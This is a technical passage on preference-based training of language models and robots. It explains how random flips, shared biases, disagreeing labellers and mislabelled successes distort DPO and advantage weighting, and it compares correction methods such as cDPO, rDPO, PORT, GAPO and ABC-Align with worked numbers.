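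The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each method's answers to reference answers, in percent.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed dataset | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| DPO, new answers compared by AI | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Cloning the best of several new answers | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

DAR did best on all three tasks, but cloning the best new answer was nearly as good on summaries and within 1.5 points on harmlessness. Much of the gain therefore came from generating new answers and choosing well among them, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow, and less from the exact form of the weights. The summaries also differed in length, from about 160 characters for DPO on the fixed dataset to 409 for cloning the best new answer, so a judge that favours longer text would exaggerate some of the gaps.

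He and colleagues also asked AI models to judge answers that people had already compared. In every combination of model and task they report, the models agreed with the human choice more often when they scored the two answers separately than when they compared them directly. For GPT-4 on harmlessness, agreement was 79.1% with scores and 55.6% with comparisons. Comparisons may be easier for people, but a method that needs a score for each answer isn't necessarily at a disadvantage with AI labellers.

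## Unreliable and disagreeing labellers

Labellers click the wrong button, misread long answers, share biases and sometimes want different things, but the methods in the previous section treat every preference label as a true record of which answer or clip is better. These problems affect the training weights, because the advantage in exp(A/β) comes from scores fitted to the labels.

### Why labels conflict

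Suppose the true scores of two answers differ by d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a careful labeller picks the better one only with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function.

The simplest kind of error is a random flip, such as mixing up the left and right buttons. It reverses the intended vote with the same probability ε, the flip rate, on every pair. The better answer then wins this share of the recorded labels:

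$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(d)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)$$

Tired or hurried labellers make more mistakes when the answers are close. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models this by replacing σ(d) with σ(αd), where α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a reward model learns every score gap d at half its true size. Halving the temperature β then restores every weight ratio, so anyone who knows α can easily undo the error.

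Flip rates also vary between people, so each labeller j may have their own rate ε_j. If one labeller flips 5% of votes and another flips 35%, and both label equally often, their pooled labels look like those of two people who each flip 20%.

Labellers who share a bias make the same mistake. If they add 0.01 to an answer's score for every extra word, they will usually prefer an answer that is 150 words longer even if its true score is 1 point lower. Collecting more labels only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

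Labellers may also disagree because they have different values. One person might want the robot to finish quickly, while another wants it to handle the object gently. Each label is a correct record of what that labeller wanted.

### What a 20% flip rate does to the weights

If two answers to the same prompt have a true score gap of 2, careful labellers would pick the better one 88% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.2, it wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 73%, of the recorded labels. An ordinary reward model doesn't account for flips, so it learns the gap that fits a 73% share, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Both advantages subtract the same baseline V(x), so they also differ by 0.99. At β = 1, the better answer gets 2.7 times the weight of the worse one, instead of the 7.4 times that the true gap would give.

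An answer that every labeller intends to choose still receives only 80% of the recorded labels. The learned gap therefore cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so at β = 1 the weight ratio cannot exceed 4. The table shows how the ratio changes with the true gap.

| True gap | Learned gap | Correct ratio, β = 1 | Ratio with flips, β = 1 | Ratio with flips, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
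| 1 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 54.6 | 3.7 | 14.0 |

Randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels never reverses the ranking of two answers, but it reduces the contrast between them, so the trained policy is closer to plain cloning. Halving β squares every ratio, which almost exactly corrects the ratio for a gap of 2 but makes it too large for small gaps and leaves it far too small for large ones.

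A lower β also magnifies errors in the learned scores. If labellers compare the two answers 100 times, the learned gap between their scores has a standard error of about 0.22. At β = 0.5, the weight ratio is 7.2, and changing the gap by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 4.6 to 11.3. With 100 clean labels and β = 1, the ratio is 7.4 and the corresponding range is 5.4 to 10.1.

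These calculations assume that the reward model averages over many labels. In most datasets each pair has only one label, so the network has to average over similar pairs. A network that memorises its training labels learns each flipped label as a real preference.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let h be the model's score gap in favour of the recorded winner, and let ℓ(h) = −log σ(h) be the ordinary loss. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

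$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)$$

Smoothing stops a single label from making the model extremely confident, but it doesn't restore the true gap. On the flipped labels in the example, it reduces the learned gap from 0.99 to 0.56.

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan subtract the opposite loss instead:

$$\hat{\ell}(h) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

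To see why this works, suppose the correct label has loss ℓ(h). With probability 1 − ε the dataset records it correctly, and with probability ε it records the reverse, which swaps h and −h. The average corrected loss is:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(h)-\varepsilon\ell(-h)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-h)-\varepsilon\ell(h)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(h)$$

The terms in ℓ(−h) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so training on flipped labels is, on average, the same as training on the intended ones.

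A third option is to keep maximum likelihood but put the flips into the model of the labels:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-h)\big]$$

Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that maximum likelihood with this loss learns at close to the best possible rate when a program flips labels to protect the labeller's privacy. Earlier theory had suggested that it learned more slowly than necessary from such labels, which was one reason for designing corrected losses.

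The effect of a single label differs greatly between the losses. The last two columns of the table show how strongly one label pushes h upwards when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label (h = −4) and when it strongly supports the label (h = 4).

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Gap learned from a true gap of 2 | Push at h = −4 | Push at h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
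| Label smoothing | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Unbiased correction | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| Flips in the likelihood | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The unbiased correction has its largest gradient where the label is most likely to be wrong, and relies on other labels to cancel the error. Its gradient also does not vanish when the model already agrees with the label, so the loss on a single label falls without limit as h grows. A large network can therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising the labels. Including the flips in the likelihood instead means that a label that contradicts a confident model has almost no effect. This protects a good model, but a model that is confidently wrong early in training will barely learn from the labels that could correct it.

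Both of these methods need the flip rate, and overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the example, assuming a flip rate of 0.1 gives a learned gap of 1.30. If the assumed rate is 0.3, even a perfect answer should get only a 70% share, so the best-fitting gap for a 73% share is infinite. Label smoothing also has a setting for ε, but a rough value is enough because the method isn't meant to recover the true gap.

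Developers can estimate ε by mixing in control pairs with obvious answers. If labellers get 40 of 200 wrong, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 26%. These control pairs measure careless clicks but give little information about errors on close pairs.

Correcting for flipped labels also requires more labels. In Weng and colleagues' bounds, a flip rate of ε multiplies the error from limited data by 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. If an adversary replaces a fraction of the labels in an unknown way, the bounds include an extra error proportional to that fraction, which doesn't shrink with more data.

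### Discarding suspicious labels

Another approach is to drop labels that are implausible under the model. RIME, a 2024 method for training robots from preference labels, keeps labels that are plausible under its reward model, reverses those with a probability near zero, and discards the rest. The basic test is whether −log P(label) exceeds a threshold. RIME doesn't need a known flip rate, but its thresholds depend on similar assumptions about how much error to expect.

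A surprising label, one that favours the worse answer, is often a real vote. With a flip rate of 0.2 and perfectly accurate scores, only 29% of these labels are flips when the true gap is 0.5, compared with 65% for a gap of 2 and 93% for a gap of 4. Filtering them out is therefore reasonably safe on easy pairs, but on closer pairs it removes mostly real votes, and the remaining labels make the better answer look much better than it is.

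Filtering for informative pairs can favour mislabelled ones. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model's own implied scores favoured the right answer by 5.5. Adding the two margins gives a simple measure of how much the model still has to learn. For this pair the sum is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a developer who selects pairs by this measure would train on the error first.

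Their alternative subtracts the absolute value of the language model's gap from the absolute value of the reward model's gap. The pair then scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on pairs selected this way than on pairs selected by the simple measure. But the new measure also gives a low score to a pair where the label is right and the language model strongly favours the wrong answer, which is the kind of mistake that preference training should correct.

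### Estimating each labeller's reliability

If the dataset records who gave each label, a program can estimate people's reliability without knowing any correct answers. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for combining doctors' assessments of patients. For preference labels with a single flip rate per person, it alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current flip rates to estimate the probability that each answer is the better one.
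2. Set each person's flip rate to the expected share of their labels that are wrong, and return to step 1.

Suppose one labeller has a flip rate of 0.1 and prefers answer A, while two others have flip rates of 0.4 and prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

A is therefore better with probability 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

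This version assumes that every pair has one correct answer. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method by Xi Chen and colleagues, allows for close pairs by combining individual reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the likelihood from the previous table with a separate flip rate ε_j for each person, and learns the scores and flip rates together. On close pairs, a label from someone with a flip rate of 0.05 carries nine times as much information as one from someone with a rate of 0.35. Learning each person's flip rate therefore makes better use of the labels than assuming 0.2 for everyone.

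The method needs labellers who judge the same pairs, or at least pairs that share some answers. It must also assume that most labellers do better than chance, because reversing all the scores and changing every ε_j to 1 − ε_j would fit the data equally well. As with ILEED's estimates of demonstrator skill, labellers who share a bias look reliable because they agree with one another, and a careful labeller who doesn't share it looks unreliable.

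### Recent tests with random flips

Zhu and colleagues' own method, PORT, weights the individual tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer. A rejected answer may be mostly correct, so they argue that a flipped label does less damage if training concentrates on the most reliable tokens. PORT ranks all the token probabilities in a training batch from 0 to 1. If F_w and F_l are the ranks of the tokens at position t in the preferred and rejected answers, the weight is:

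$$w_t = \gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_l - F_w)\big)$$

Tokens at a position get less weight if the model finds the rejected answer's token much more likely than the preferred answer's. The two tokens may be largely unrelated, since they only share a position. Zhu and colleagues derive an ideal weight that depends on the flip rate and on how strongly a token affects training. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank difference between the two tokens correlated at 0.45 with the quantity that the ideal weight uses, so it is a rough substitute that does not require a known flip rate.

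They flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and answers, and trained two language models. The table gives win rates in percent, judged by a GPT model and averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Protection | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 56.8 | 46.3 |
| cDPO | label smoothing | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| rDPO | unbiased correction | 62.1 | 50.4 |
| fDPO | filtering | 60.7 | 48.7 |
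| SamS | filtering | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| Dr.DPO | weights on pairs | 61.6 | 52.5 |
| PORT | weights on tokens | 67.6 | 53.6 |

Every form of protection helped, and the unbiased correction did better than smoothing on both models. PORT beat SamS by 2.8 points on LLaMA2-7B, but SamS was slightly ahead on Qwen3-4B. With PORT's settings of γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, all weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02. Setting every weight to 1.5 would have the same effect as raising DPO's β by half, so part of the gain may not come from finding unreliable tokens.

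On a harmlessness dataset, Zhu and colleagues compared flipping 40% of labels at random with concentrating errors on close pairs. PORT's win rate was 65.9% with random flips and 62.5% with concentrated errors. Dr.DPO and SamS also did about three points worse with concentrated errors, while plain DPO scored about 53% with both. Tests that use only random flips may therefore overstate how much these methods help with human errors.

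Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, instead look for pairs where the model's preference is easily weakened. Their method, geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO), slightly changes the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its average preference for the recorded winners in a batch. It then measures how far each pair's score gap falls and gives less weight to pairs with a large fall. Each training step takes about twice as long as in SimPO, the simpler method GAPO builds on.

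With 20% random flips, the flipped pairs had only 16.9% less weight than the clean ones after one pass through the data, which reduces their share of the total weight from 20% to 17.2%. If that were the only effect, the learned gap in the earlier example would rise from 0.99 to 1.10, still far from 2. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30.1% were flipped, so a low weight doesn't identify an error. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to classify labels.

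GAPO still predicted held-out preferences better than DPO at every rate of random flips. Its lead was 3.5 points with no added flips and ranged from 2.0 to 4.3 points with them, so most of the improvement seems to come from something other than resistance to flips.

### Biased labels

Cho and colleagues also flipped labels according to answer length, which made shorter answers look better. The table shows the percentage of held-out preferences that the trained models predicted correctly.

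| Flip rate (%) | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

The biased flips did far more damage than random flips at the same rate. Dr.DPO was designed for noisy labels, but with biased flips it did worse than both chance and plain DPO. It gives less weight to pairs that fit the model badly, and if the model has learned the bias, those pairs are probably the correctly labelled ones.

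Correcting a shared bias requires some labels without it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. They label the trusted pairs both ways, which shows how the cheap labels change the direction of training. Let g_T be the training gradient from trusted labels on a small set of pairs, g_C the gradient from cheap labels on the same pairs, and G_C the gradient from cheap labels on a much larger set. The method uses:

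$$\hat{g} = (1-a-b)\,g_C + a\,g_T + b\,G_C$$

With a = 0 and b = 1, the gradient estimate uses only the cheap labels. With a = 1, it becomes g_T + b(G_C − g_C). The term in brackets averages to zero, so the cheap labels reduce random variation without adding bias. Values of a between 0 and 1 leave a bias of (1 − a)B, where B is the bias of the cheap labels' gradient.

Some bias can be worthwhile. When a = 1, the variance can't fall below S/n, however many cheap labels there are. Here n is the number of trusted labels in each training step, and S measures the variation in their gradients that the cheap labels can't predict. With very many cheap labels, the setting with the smallest average squared error is:

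$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Suppose B² is 0.02 and S is 1. With 50 trusted labels, a* is 0.5, so half the bias remains. With 450, a* is 0.9 and a tenth remains. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training by comparing gradients, so it doesn't need a flip rate.

In one test, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with trusted labels on 5% of about 80,000 pairs. Other reward models supplied the cheap labels, which differed from the trusted ones mainly on features such as length and formatting. PP-SSL is an earlier method that keeps a = 1. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

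| Agreement of cheap labels with trusted ones | Trusted labels only | Simple pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Simple pooling helps when the cheap labels are fairly good, but at 66% agreement it is already worse than discarding them. ABC-Align did best throughout. Its result in the bottom row is puzzling because the cheap labels there came from an untrained scoring layer and agreed with the trusted ones no more often than chance. Frankel and colleagues explain that the method then relies mainly on trusted labels, which accounts for the lack of harm but not for a gain of five points. The test used biased models in place of biased people. ABC-Align also requires someone to decide which labels to trust, and any bias in the trusted labels will remain.

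### When labellers want different things

Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. If the labels don't record who gave them, they look the same as labels from people who all prefer short answers but click the wrong button 30% of the time. Treating the disagreement as noise and correcting for it with ε = 0.3 would make short answers appear infinitely better, which removes the minority's preferences altogether.

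Asking each person to label the same comparison twice can distinguish random errors from differences in preference. The two labels agree 58% of the time if everyone wants short answers but makes random errors, and always agree if people belong to two groups with fixed preferences.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can't, in general, tell from anonymous labels which answer has the highest average score across groups of people. One example has three equally large groups judging summaries.

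| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but DPO narrowly ranks it first. Against the long summary, it gets 5% of group A's votes and 73% of the votes in each of the other groups, or 50.3% overall, and it beats the short summary by the same margin. The labels include group A's preference for the long summary, but pooling them hides how strong it is.

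When labellers come from groups with different preferences, DPO ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives in the dataset, a rule called Borda count. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developers included. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 opinion survey questions, using scores estimated for different political groups. For 20% of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking.

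They propose two remedies that use more information about labellers. The first collects two labels from each person and estimates how much the score gap varies between groups. If the average gap is Δ, the share of votes for the better answer is approximately:

$$\sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

The second derivative σ″ is negative when Δ is positive, so disagreement moves the vote share towards 50%. A model that includes this term can attribute a close vote to disagreement instead of a small average gap. In a simulation with three groups, the correction moved DPO's policy away from compromise answers and towards those with the highest average score.

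The other remedy is to ask someone from every group about each pair and train only on unanimous votes. In the summary example, all three groups prefer the long summary in 6.9% of cases and the medium one in 2.5%. The long summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous votes and is correctly ranked above the medium one. The odds of 2.7 equal e¹, where 1 is the sum of the three groups' score gaps. But this method discards more than 90% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this general kind that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard pairs on which the groups disagree.

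They tested the unanimous method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three simulated groups that preferred different lengths. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They drew new votes for each pair until the groups agreed, so the test doesn't measure how much discarding data hurts performance. Training one reward model per group and averaging their scores wastes less data, but it requires knowing the groups and having enough labels from each.

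Averaging preferences is a choice about whose preferences count. Shirali and colleagues show that it follows from giving everyone equal weight, but acknowledge that policymakers might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people. For a robot that works in one person's home, a separate policy for that person may be better than one based on any average.

### Wrong success labels

The success labels in robot datasets can be wrong too. Suppose the reward is 1 for a recorded success, and people mark a fraction u of failures as successes and a fraction v of successes as failures. If these errors don't depend on what happened in the episode, the recorded value is:

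$$V'(s) = u + (1-u-v)\,V(s)$$

The same formula applies to Q(s,a), so every advantage is multiplied by 1 − u − v. In the crooked-nut example, with u and v both at 0.1, the advantage of straightening falls from +0.30 to +0.24 and the advantage of pushing changes from −0.20 to −0.16. Lowering β by 20% restores the original weights exactly because this scaling is linear, unlike the compression of preference scores.

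Some failures are harder to see than others. A jammed nut can look seated on camera, while a nut on the table is obviously a failure. If labellers mark half of the nine jams from pushing as successes, the recorded value of pushing rises from 0.25 to 0.63. If they mark more than two thirds as successes, pushing appears better than straightening, and advantage weighting will teach the robot to push, which usually jams the nut. Lowering β would strengthen this preference for pushing.

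Wrong labels do more damage when failure has a large penalty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the return, a recorded failure subtracts another 1,000, and labellers mark 5% of successes as failures. These mistakes add noise with a standard deviation of about 218 steps to the returns. Averaging over 100 similar recordings still leaves an error of about 22 steps, or more than a second at twenty steps a second, so the value network may not distinguish a quick grasp from a slow one.

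The effect of a wrong label also depends on how the network learns values. With Monte Carlo returns, one wrong label changes the target for every step of the episode. Bootstrapping can reduce the effect by averaging over other recordings that pass through similar situations. A method that fits a high expectile directly to returns is more vulnerable to wrong labels, as well as to lucky outcomes.
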